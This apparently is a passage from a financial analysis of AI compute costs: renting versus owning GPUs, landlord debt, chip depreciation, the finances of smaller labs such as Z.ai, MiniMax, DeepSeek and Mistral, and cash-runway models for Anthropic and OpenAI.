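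> capital cost per hour = *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) ÷ (8,760 × *u*)

Here *P* is the price, *r* the interest rate, *n* the chip's life in years, and *u* the share of hours it is in use. At 6% interest, the owner pays $9,496 a year for 7,884 hours, or $1.20 an hour. At 18%, it pays $12,791 a year, or $1.62 an hour.

The 18% is an assumed rate for a lab that can't borrow much and has to buy chips largely with money from shareholders, who expect a high return. A landlord that borrows at 6% can charge such a lab 42 cents more than its own capital cost, a markup of about 35%, before buying becomes cheaper for the lab.

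The chip also needs a building, power and staff. 22V Research puts the rate for a building with power at $2 billion a year per gigawatt, or $2,000 per kilowatt. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, so its space and power cost about 36 cents an hour.

That excludes staff and repairs, which Oracle's accounts help estimate. Of the $2.79 billion rise in the cost of delivering cloud and software, about $1.81 billion was depreciation. Each extra dollar of depreciation therefore came with about 55 cents of other costs. If Oracle writes off a $40,000 chip over six years, about the life it assumes for its servers, those other costs come to 46 cents an hour. This is 10 cents more than the first estimate, a plausible amount for running the site. The table below adds 45 cents.

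| Who pays for the chip | Capital cost per hour | Full cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord at 6%, five-year life | $1.20 | $1.65 |
| Lab at 9%, five-year life | $1.30 | $1.75 |
| Lab at 18%, five-year life | $1.62 | $2.07 |
| Landlord at 6%, three-year life | $1.90 | $2.35 |

The landlord can still add only 42 cents, which is 25% of the full cost.

The newest chips cost much more than $40,000. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital assets in the quarter to August and delivered more than 300,000 GPUs in roughly the same period, or up to $95,000 per GPU, though some of the money was for other equipment and later deliveries. At that price, the costs per hour would be about twice as high, but the percentages would change little because newer chips also use more power.

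### What a lab pays for not owning

A cloud provider with Oracle's 32% gross margin would charge $1.91 an hour for the $40,000 chip if it wrote the chip off over six years, or $2.15 over five. At those prices, renting would cost about as much as owning for a lab with an 18% cost of capital. For a lab that could borrow at 9%, the rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, renting would cost 9% to 23% more than owning.

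Market rents were in line with this in 2024, when renting an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour, but they have risen since. If the 30% increase reported by Epoch AI started from about $2, the rent had reached about $2.60 by May 2026. That is 26% more than it would cost to own the chip at 18%, and almost 50% more than at 9%. At that price, almost any lab that already had chips and somewhere to put them would have been better off than one that had to rent. But a lab that needed capacity within weeks couldn't have got it by ordering chips and a building.

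Anthropic could now afford to buy rather than lease. If its cost of capital is 9% and the companies it leases from earn the same margins as Oracle, owning would cut its compute costs by 8% to 19%, or $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion at the third quarter's rate of spending. That saving equals 5% to 11% of its revenue, which is large compared with its profit after share-based pay of 8% of revenue. These estimates are rough, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and its suppliers' margins differ. The saving would also disappear if shareholders expected a return of 18%, as they may well do after the shares opened a third above their sale price.

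CoreWeave has little or no borrowing advantage to pass on to Anthropic, since its unsecured bonds cost about as much as Anthropic's notes. It can still offer speed, experience and chips that are already running.

A landlord with many tenants can also keep its chips busier. Oracle had customers for 97.9% of its GPUs in the quarter to August, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that level, each hour of GPU use costs Oracle about 8% less than it would cost an owner that used its chips 90% of the time. A small lab with uneven needs could share in this saving by renting for short periods, but not under a take-or-pay contract, where it would also pay for idle hours.

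### How long chips keep their value

All these sums depend on how long a chip stays useful. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were writing off chips too slowly, over five or six years rather than the two or three he thought more realistic. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and named Oracle among the companies whose profits it would inflate most.

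Oracle's depreciation was $3.2 billion in the quarter to August. If its equipment lasted only half as long as Oracle assumes, the true figure would be about $6.3 billion, and operating profit would fall from $6.7 billion to $3.6 billion. Oracle could still pay its interest, but with a much smaller margin.

Nvidia replied that its customers base their four-to-six-year estimates on experience, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. Intrator said that CoreWeave had re-rented a batch of H100s for within 5% of the original price when the first contract ended. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable, because older chips need more electricity to do the same work.

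Burry is right about that, but an owner will normally keep a chip running as long as the rent covers its running costs. On the figures above, an H100's rent would have to drop by more than 80%, from $2.60 to below 45 cents, before the chip was worth switching off. The exception is a site short of power, where a newer chip could make better use of the old one's space and electricity. Many sites are short of power, so owners could retire chips while the rent still covers their running costs.

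The evidence from 2026 so far favours the companies. In the quarter to May, Oracle's contracts for 35,000 GPUs came up for renewal. Customers renewed 92% of them, and Oracle found other customers for most of the rest, according to Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* (2026). In the next quarter, Oracle renewed or re-rented expiring capacity at prices 20% above those in the previous contracts. Most of those chips were at least four years old, so they predate the H100. In August, Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reported that CoreWeave was renting out older chips at prices last seen years earlier and charging record prices for the newest.

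A three-year life was clearly too short for these chips. But customers were renting them during a severe shortage, when almost any working accelerator had a use, and 35,000 chips is a small sample for a company that now delivers more than 300,000 in a quarter. A stronger test will come around 2030, when contracts for the many chips installed in 2025 and 2026 start to expire. Rents could fall a long way if supply has caught up by then. Sale prices for used chips would be better evidence than rents, because a buyer has to judge what a chip will earn for the rest of its life.

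Renting is a worse deal if chips last longer than expected. If the $40,000 chip could earn $1 an hour for two years after a five-year lease ends, the landlord would keep that income, which would be worth about 18 cents for every hour of the lease. If the chip is instead worthless after three years, a lab on a three-year contract has done well, because its landlord needed $2.35 an hour and probably charged less. A lab with a five-year take-or-pay contract would have to keep paying for two more years.

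### How a lab's promise supports a loan

Lenders consider both what the chips are worth and who has promised to rent them. CoreWeave has often put chips and the customer's contract into a separate subsidiary, which borrows to pay for the chips. The subsidiary uses the customer's payments to cover running costs and pay the lenders, then passes the rest to CoreWeave. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and look for another customer.

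Suppose a cloud provider buys 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, for a total of $1 billion, and a lab agrees to rent them for five years at $2.07 per chip per hour.

| Each year | Loan at 6% | Loan at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from the lab | $408 million | $408 million |
| Running costs | −$89 million | −$89 million |
| Loan payments | −$237 million | −$271 million |
| Left for the landlord | $82 million | $49 million |
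| Rent cut that would leave nothing | 20% | 12% |

(Lenders would usually want the landlord to put in some of its own money, which would make the payments smaller.)

The landlord that borrows at 11% can't survive as large a rent cut as one that borrows at a lower rate, so its lenders have more reason to worry about the lab's finances. They charge 11% partly because of that worry.

The contract should also last as long as the loan. If the lab in this example had signed for only three years, the landlord borrowing at 6% would still owe about $435 million when the lab left, and would have to repay it by renting out three-year-old chips.

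Oracle has a similar problem with buildings, which it mostly leases from developers. At the end of November 2025, it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and generally for 15 to 19 years, whereas its contract with OpenAI lasts about five. At 22V Research's rate, 4.5 gigawatts of buildings and power would cost Oracle about $90 billion over the ten years after that contract ended, though it could stop buying some of the power. Anthropic carries this risk itself when it leases buildings directly, while OpenAI has largely passed it to Oracle. The chip-hour comparison leaves out this benefit to OpenAI.

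The European Central Bank estimated in November 2026 that commitments outside large technology companies' balance sheets exceed $4 trillion. The figure is hard to interpret because two companies can make commitments for the same data centre. For example, Oracle owes rent to a developer, and OpenAI owes Oracle for the capacity in the building. Adding the two commitments together would overstate the site's cost but not necessarily the financial risk, because Oracle is relying on OpenAI's payments to pay the developer, and the developer is relying on Oracle's rent to pay its lenders.

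### How a landlord's trouble reaches the lab

The most common problem is that sites are finished late. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was behind schedule. In September 2026, analysts asked Oracle about possible delays at two sites of about a gigawatt each. The New Mexico site still needed an air permit for the fuel cells that will power it, and Oracle and the local utilities were still changing the power plans for the Wisconsin site. Oracle said construction was on track at both sites and that neither would affect its revenue forecast for the year to May 2027.

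A lab doesn't normally pay for capacity it hasn't received, but it may have to find a replacement at short notice, at prices like those Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter. Oracle points out that a gigawatt site opens in stages over many quarters, so a delay affects only part of the capacity at a time. Opening in stages makes a short delay easier to manage, but wouldn't help a lab much if the permit never came.

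A lab may also have to cover its landlord's higher costs. According to Zacks, Oracle agrees to a fixed price only when its own costs are certain enough, and otherwise passes changes on to the customer. Raising the landlord's interest rate from 6% to 7% adds only 3 cents, or 2%, to the cost of an hour. A lab would suffer much more if lenders refused to finance its next site.

If a landlord went bankrupt, its lenders would have good reason to keep a paying lab connected, because the chips would still work and the lenders would still want the rent. The lab would be more likely to lose capacity that the landlord hadn't built yet, and any money the lab had paid in advance.

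Customers who pay Oracle in advance are in effect lending it money, and they prepaid $11.4 billion in the quarter to August alone. By June, Oracle had signed $75 billion of contracts under which customers either pay in advance or supply their own chips. Most of the $30 billion or more in contracts that it signed in the next quarter had similar terms.

A lab that supplies the chips or the cash loses one of the main reasons to rent, which is that the landlord's ability to borrow cheaply makes up for its profit margin. The lab bears its own cost of capital and still pays Oracle a margin, which Oracle says is no lower on these contracts. The lab still gets a building, a power connection and an experienced operator, which may be reason enough to rent while all three are scarce.

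### What lenders think of the two landlords

Oracle wants customers to pay in advance because it has found it harder to justify borrowing. It spent $55.7 billion on capital assets in the year to May 2026, above its $50 billion target, while investors were already worried about its debt, according to The Standard's *Oracle’s AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. It then sold $20 billion of new shares in one quarter. Free cash flow that quarter was −$5.4 billion, and would have been −$16.8 billion without customers' prepayments.

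*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value* (Prior, 2026) reported that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had been rising before its investor day in October 2026, and that investors had similar concerns about CoreWeave. Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new debt and equity through May 2030. It also forecast free cash flow of $30 billion in the year to May 2029, compared with −$24 billion in the year to May 2026. Its shares rose about 11% that day.

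Oracle had about $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August. With another $20 billion, it could cover shortfalls of $16.8 billion a quarter for less than a year. To keep its promise, it therefore needs customers to continue prepaying until its new sites earn enough to replace the prepayments. Oracle says each site starts generating cash very soon after it is fully running. That is plausible given Oracle's margins, but it depends on OpenAI paying its bills, and OpenAI's income doesn't yet cover its costs.

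CoreWeave is in a weaker position. In November it ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, and one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts, so they would be among the last to recover anything if CoreWeave failed. CoreWeave could still borrow against new contracts, but lenders would look closely at the customers who signed them. A contract with Microsoft would support a larger or cheaper loan than one with a loss-making lab.

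## Smaller labs: Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Mistral and those that gave up

Most labs have neither Anthropic's revenue nor a parent company with Google's profits. Z.ai and MiniMax are the easiest to examine because they are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and sells them mainly to programmers and businesses. MiniMax makes language models, the video generator Hailuo and apps for chatting with AI characters. Both retrain often. Z.ai, for example, released six versions of GLM in about 11 months.

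### What Z.ai and MiniMax earn and lose

The Z.ai and MiniMax results below are unaudited and cover the first half of 2026. They come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
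| All R&D | $317 million | $297 million |
| R&D compute (estimate) | about $260 million | about $240 million |
| Serving compute | at most $105 million | at most $96 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Neither company says how much of its 2026 R&D spending went on compute. The estimates assume about four-fifths, which was Z.ai's share a year earlier, based on Epoch AI's figures. The upper limit on each company's spending on serving compute is its whole cost of revenue.

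Both companies make a small profit on serving customers. MiniMax points out that its gross margin is up from 12% a year earlier, but the margin nearly halved in the last six months of that period. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives audited full-year results that imply a margin of about 34% for the second half of 2025. Over the same six months, sales to developers and businesses rose from about a third of revenue to 63%. Those customers probably use more compute per dollar they pay than users of MiniMax's apps.

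Z.ai's gross margin fell from 50% to 26% in a year, but the fall is less worrying because it came from a shift to cloud sales, where the margin rose from about zero to 25%. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, where the customer pays for the compute. Cloud sales, where Z.ai pays, now bring in 87% of revenue.

Z.ai also reported that its cost of serving a token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while its average price had doubled. If both changes had applied to all its cloud sales for the whole half-year, the margin on those sales would have been above 90%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come late in the period or affected only part of the traffic.

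Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax earns nearly enough to pay for its next models. For each dollar spent on R&D, Z.ai made 12 cents of gross profit and MiniMax made 7 cents, while Anthropic made $1.43 in the same six months. At their current gross margins, Z.ai would need almost ten times its revenue to cover its current R&D and overheads, and MiniMax would need about 17 times. With gross margins of 50%, they would need five or six times their revenue.

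Growth on that scale is possible. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that MiniMax's annualised revenue was $800 million in August, more than three times its rate in the first half. Mo and Baptista report in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that analysts at J.P. Morgan expected Z.ai to take in 5 billion yuan in 2026. To do that, Z.ai would need about four times as much revenue in the second half as in the first. The analysts also expected an adjusted profit by 2028. But R&D spending is growing too. MiniMax spent 2.3 times as much on R&D in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months.

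For now, investors are covering the losses. In July Z.ai raised about $4.0 billion by issuing new shares equal to only 4% of its existing ones. That would cover almost seven years of losses at the first half's rate. It could raise so much because investors valued it very highly, and they may not do so again. Its stock had lost nearly half its value by the end of August.

MiniMax raised about $2.0 billion in the same month, but about 40% of it came from bonds that fall due in 2027 and can be converted into shares at HK$335 each. Sacra's figure for the company's market value implies a share price of only about HK$183 in mid-October. Unless the price rises by more than 80%, bondholders will want their money back, and MiniMax will owe them about $830 million. It could pay that from its cash, which was about $3.4 billion after the July fundraising. It was also preparing to list in mainland China,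 according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

### The same spending with much less revenue

Epoch AI compared the two companies' spending with Anthropic's. It used prospectuses for the two companies and, for Anthropic, press reports that predate Anthropic's own prospectus. The periods differ in length, so the last row gives the best comparison.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
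|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving compute | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| All spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

R&D compute took 42% of spending at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. The smaller labs therefore divide their spending much as Anthropic does, and their losses are larger relative to their size mainly because they sell so little.

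These figures are rough. Denain and Wu, also at Epoch AI, put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, slightly less than the table shows for just nine of those months. Their twelve-month total for Z.ai would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, which seems far too low. But even if the figures were off by a factor of two, both companies would still have spent more on R&D compute than they earned.

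The gap in compute did not close in 2026. If Z.ai and MiniMax had spent everything except staff pay on compute in the first half of the year, their combined bill would have been about $770 million, less than 9% of Anthropic's. On the same assumption, Z.ai earned 36 cents for each dollar of compute and MiniMax 31 cents. The true figures are somewhat higher, because some of that money went on advertising, offices and data. (Z.ai publishes a similar ratio, but gives only its growth, about 14-fold in a year, and not its level.)

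Anthropic earned about 50 cents per dollar of compute in the first half of 2025 and $1.80 a year later, so a lab can raise a ratio this low quickly. Anthropic did it with models that customers would pay a high price for, which is harder for a lab that attracts customers mainly by being cheaper.

### Rented chips, many of them Chinese

MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for R&D, according to Denain and Wu. In the first nine months of 2025 it bought $58 million of cloud services, about a third of its total compute, from Alibaba, one of its shareholders. It may also have started to buy equipment. The property and equipment on its balance sheet grew from $1.6 million to $75 million in the first half of 2026, and it had paid about another $100 million in long-term prepayments and similar items.

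Z.ai owns and leases some servers but gets most of its compute from outside suppliers. The US government put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to sell it chips. It now serves many of its customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Their memory is smaller and slower than Z.ai would like, so it had to write its own serving software to compensate. Z.ai reports that, for coding, the chips now cost about as much per token as the usual imported GPUs.

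It can't own most of those chips. All its property and equipment was worth $127 million at the end of June, and more than $50 million of that came from a company it had just bought. The rest works out to only about $700 per chip.

Renting gives both labs some protection if growth slows. Neither reported significant capital commitments at the end of June. Capital commitments cover only purchases of assets, so the labs could still have signed long cloud contracts, but their accounts show no commitments close to Anthropic's $900 billion. They could cut their losses sharply by training less, although they would soon be selling older models.

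The risk is that a supplier raises its prices or cuts them off. Z.ai had prepaid about $185 million, mostly for computing services, by the end of June, up from $17 million six months earlier. It also owed other compute suppliers $212 million. Suppliers evidently gave it credit, but some required payment in advance.

### What following the leaders saves

A lab that is months behind can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this example and estimates how much followers can save.

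The largest saving probably comes from training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI thinks these may have contained 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to give smaller models much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. It guesses that distillation lets a lab match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. These labs had roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute.

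Copying has limits. A distilled model often does better on popular tests than in general use, and a leader can keep its best model away from rivals. Copying a method also takes time, because the follower still has to train a model with it, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps improving its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't copy everything.

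Following the leading labs can also make each new version cheap. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai spent one month giving it more reinforcement learning. In the company's own coding test, it completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2. The leading labs do this too, so it doesn't help a follower catch up, but it lets a lab with little money release a better model every couple of months.

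Customers get much of the benefit. When several labs can offer a similar model, and some let anyone download theirs, none can charge much more than the cost of serving it. In May 2024, for example, DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price, and within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its own models by 97%. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were again cutting prices in 2026. Gross margins of 18% at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai, against 85% at Anthropic, are consistent with this kind of competition, though the companies may not all count the same costs.

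Z.ai's price rises are a partial exception. It doubled its average price while use of its cloud platform grew more than 40-fold, probably because its models had improved and compute was scarce everywhere. But in August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says is better than GLM-5.2, at a tenth of the price. A follower can raise prices for a while, but it then has to stay ahead of the other followers.

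### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of cheap training. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so training would have taken about eight weeks.

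The figure covered pretraining, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and a short final stage of training. It left out staff, data and, as the report stated, earlier research and experiments. If V3's final run used between a tenth and a quarter of the total R&D compute behind it, as final runs did at the three labs Denain and Wu studied, that total would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million.

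The published cost of V3 also assumes rented chips, but DeepSeek didn't rent them. Buying 2,048 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, would cost $82 million. DeepSeek and High-Flyer had many more than that. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before US export controls began. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek never confirmed this estimate, and outsiders can't easily check it. If it is right, spreading the server cost over five years gives about $320 million a year, or 57 times the published cost of V3.

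The $5.6 million was therefore a reasonable estimate of one narrow cost and showed that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but it was not evidence that a lab could reach the frontier for that amount.

DeepSeek also published an unusually detailed account of its serving costs in March 2025. Its chips cost about $87,000 for one day at the same assumed rent. If DeepSeek had sold every token at the full price of its R1 model, it would have earned $562,000 that day, a serving margin of 85%. Its actual revenue was much lower because its app was free and many customers paid less. So a lab with low prices can still earn a good margin on paying customers if it serves them efficiently enough.

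The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, and the lab avoided outside investors. By October 2026, DeepSeek was raising money at a proposed valuation of $75 billion, according to Sacra. That was about 75 times its annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $1 billion a year. Its plans evidently now cost more than High-Flyer wants to pay. Selling 5% of the company at that valuation would raise nearly $4 billion, several hundred times the published cost of training V3.

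### Mistral borrows to buy its own chips

Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, began by renting computing power from cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The loan was its first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026), and the site was due to open in the second quarter.

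The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. Oracle has been spending up to $95,000 for each GPU it installs, so the banks may have lent Mistral between about two-thirds and nearly all of the cost. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as the first limited-recourse loan for GPUs in Europe. With such a loan, the lenders can claim the project's chips and income if the borrower stops paying, but have little or no claim on the rest of the company, so Mistral could lose the data centre and still keep its models.

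OpenAI, which is far larger, had found it very expensive to borrow for its own data centres. Mistral was borrowing much less, and one of its lenders was Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. Mistral also had a strong customer in Nvidia. According to Gide, Mistral's law firm, Mistral will make the data centre available to Nvidia and others. If Nvidia pays for some of the capacity, the banks are relying partly on Nvidia's credit, much as the lenders to OpenAI's Ohio landlord are.

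The banks haven't published the interest rate. At 8% over five years, Mistral would pay about $208 million a year. That is about half of its annualised revenue in February, which chief executive Arthur Mensch told the Financial Times had passed $400 million. But Mistral also plans to let customers train and run their own models on the chips. If it rented out all of them at $2.60 an hour each, the price of an older H100 in May 2026, and kept them in use 90% of the time, it would take in about $283 million a year. Newer chips should fetch more. The data centre could therefore pay for itself as a cloud business, but Mistral can't rent out the chips it uses for its own research.

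Mensch considers infrastructure in Europe critical both for serving customers and for keeping European AI independent, according to W.Media's *Mistral raises US$ 830 million in debt financing* (2026). Some European governments and companies would rather not depend on American clouds, and a lab that controls its own machines can charge them for an alternative. This gives Mistral a reason to own its infrastructure that has little to do with the hourly cost of a chip.

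Mistral still rents some of the data-centre capacity it needs. In February it committed €1.2 billion to a project in Sweden, where it will lease a data centre from EcoDataCenter, and it wants 200 megawatts in all by 2027, according to Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?*. That is about 2% of the capacity Anthropic is expected to have that year. Mistral doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether its income covers its research.

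### Three labs that left the frontier

Stability AI, Inflection AI and Character.AI all stopped competing to build the best models in 2024. They were chosen because they are well known and gave up, so they can't show how often labs fail. The sums involved were also far smaller than today's. Stability AI's 2023 compute budget would have paid for less than one day of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, and everything Inflection raised would have paid for about two weeks.

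**Stability AI** ran out of money to pay for its cloud computing. The London company released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and raised $101 million that October. A year later it was on track to spend $99 million on compute and $54 million on wages and other expenses in 2023, against about $11 million of revenue, Forbes reported in March 2024. It had underpaid Amazon for its July compute, was putting off the next bills, and owed smaller amounts to Google and CoreWeave.

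Stable Diffusion was very popular, but people could download it and run it themselves, so it brought in little money. Emad Mostaque, the founder, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. By then several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left, and some later started a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

In June 2024 new investors put about $80 million into Stability AI. The Information reported that suppliers forgave about $100 million of its debt and released it from about $300 million in future payments. Stability AI survived because its suppliers accepted a loss they could easily afford. It now makes image, video and audio tools for media companies, and has since signed partnerships with the advertising group WPP, Warner Music and Universal Music.

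**Inflection AI** still had money, but almost no income. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised about $1.5 billion. Its friendly chatbot, Pi, was free and had about a million daily users. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cluster would have cost about $480 million a year, so the $1.5 billion would have covered roughly three years of rent with nothing left for staff.

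Inflection's last big model, Inflection-2.5, came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests in March 2024. To stay competitive, Inflection would have had to pay for a much larger model, and it had no revenue to show investors. Later that month, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. Investors made a modest profit.

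The rest of Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company would no longer try to compete with the companies training the next generation of models.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start **Character.AI**, which raised about $193 million. Its app, where people chat with invented characters, had around 20 million monthly users, but most of them paid nothing. A year after the founders left Character.AI, its annualised revenue was still only about $30 million, according to its chief executive at the time.

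Character.AI hasn't published its compute bill, but serving doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In June 2024 the company reported that it had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022. Training was harder to pay for. Dominic Perella, who ran the company after the founders left, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up.

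In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went to Google with about 30 researchers, and Shazeer became one of the technical leads for Gemini. Google had far more compute than a start-up could afford.

Character.AI kept its app and began to rely more on open models from other companies, which freed it from the cost of retraining. It still faced lawsuits from several families over harm to their children, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

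## What happens to the payments if revenue growth slows

Anthropic could make all its contracted payments before 2031 even if its revenue stopped growing now, but doing so would use up nearly all of its investors' money. OpenAI would need new money by about 2028 even if its revenue grew as fast as it plans. Both results come from simple models that anyone can rerun with other inputs.

### Anthropic's cash to the end of 2030

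The model starts with $249.5 billion: Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, plus the $117.6 billion from its November share sale, before fees. Its contracted payments come to $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The cash left on that date would be

> *C* + 4.25 × (*R* − *O*) − *M*

Here *C* is the $249.5 billion, *R* is average yearly revenue, *O* is yearly costs other than compute, *M* is the $451.6 billion, and 4.25 is the number of years from October 2026 to December 2030. The model sets *O* at 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay, which uses no cash. These assumptions give an operating cash flow of about $2.5 billion for the third quarter, close to the roughly $2.7 billion implied by the nine-month total of $6.6 billion that Sacra reports.

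Anthropic needs revenue to average $65 billion a year, slightly less than its third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion, to avoid running out of cash before the end of 2030. Without the share sale, it would have needed $103 billion a year.

The table assumes that Anthropic makes the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 at an even rate of about $117 billion a year. A fast-growing Anthropic would want more compute than it has ordered, so the model sets its payments at 58% of revenue, the same share as in the third quarter, whenever that exceeds the contracted amount.

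| Revenue from October 2026 | Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Cash in September 2027 | Cash at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | $194 billion | $279 billion | Still rising |
| Growth halves to 23% a quarter | $118 billion | $265 billion | Still rising |
| Growth halves again every quarter | $94 billion | $248 billion | $115 billion |
| Stays flat at the third quarter's pace | $68 billion | $228 billion | $8 billion |
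| Falls by a quarter, while other costs don't fall | $51 billion | $211 billion | None from spring 2030; $64 billion short by December |

Anthropic can't keep growing at 47% a quarter for long, because its revenue would approach $900 billion in the second year. But it doesn't need to grow that fast to make its contracted payments. Covering them from income would take revenue of about $160 billion a year, twice October's pace. After one year of growth at 23% a quarter, revenue would be running at $157 billion a year, and Anthropic could then stop growing and still cover almost all of the payments. Keeping the payments to half of revenue would take revenue of about $234 billion a year.

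If revenue stayed flat, then from October 2027 Anthropic would spend about $68 billion a year more than it collected. Its payments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year after 2030, but they will probably be higher than that in the early 2030s, because the Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036. With flat revenue, Anthropic would therefore probably need new money in 2031. Without the share sale, it would have run out of money in the spring of 2029.

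Two revenue projections by Cape Fear Advisors for the same twelve months provide a useful check. The high projection, $193.6 billion, assumes that the third quarter's growth repeats. The low projection, $81.7 billion, assumes that the third quarter's slowdown continues, which matches growth falling by about two-thirds each quarter, to 15%, then 5%, then almost nothing. Revenue would then level off at about $84 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate was already close to that by the end of October, so its revenue will probably exceed the low projection.

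### How much the schedule could change

The prospectus doesn't list all the payments by year. Cape Fear Advisors found a partial table that shows $5.2 billion due in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, but the table leaves out leases that have not begun. If total payments also rise each year, Anthropic will pay less in 2028 and more in 2030 than the model assumes. Its cash at the end of 2030 would be the same, and a company with falling revenue would run out of cash only a month or two later.

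Two other uncertainties are larger, but they roughly cancel out. About $209.5 billion of the payments due after September 2027 are conditional, so Anthropic might never have to pay them. If they follow the same timetable as the rest, about $96 billion would fall due before 2031. Sean also notes that the table of obligations omits the later TPUs from Google, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031. About three-quarters of that, or $94 billion to $113 billion, would fall due before 2031.

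The model also excludes new commitments, though Anthropic will probably sign more. Its minimum commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two versions of the prospectus, as Rijo reported. Interest would help a little. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would earn about $25 billion on its cash by the end of 2030 at a 4% interest rate.

### A rougher model for OpenAI

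OpenAI has not published its cash balance or a schedule of payments, so the only starting point is its July forecast for 2026 to 2030. The forecast has $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of compute spending and a cash shortfall of $278 billion, which implies other costs of about $262 billion, or 31% of revenue. The table keeps that percentage and the planned compute spending fixed and changes only revenue.

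| Case | Revenue, 2026 to 2030 | New money needed on top of March's $122 billion | Compute OpenAI could afford without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast | $840 billion | $156 billion | $700 billion |
| Growth halves, from 77% to 38% a year | $380 billion | $470 billion | $385 billion |
| Flat at $50 billion a year from 2027 | $236 billion | $570 billion | $284 billion |

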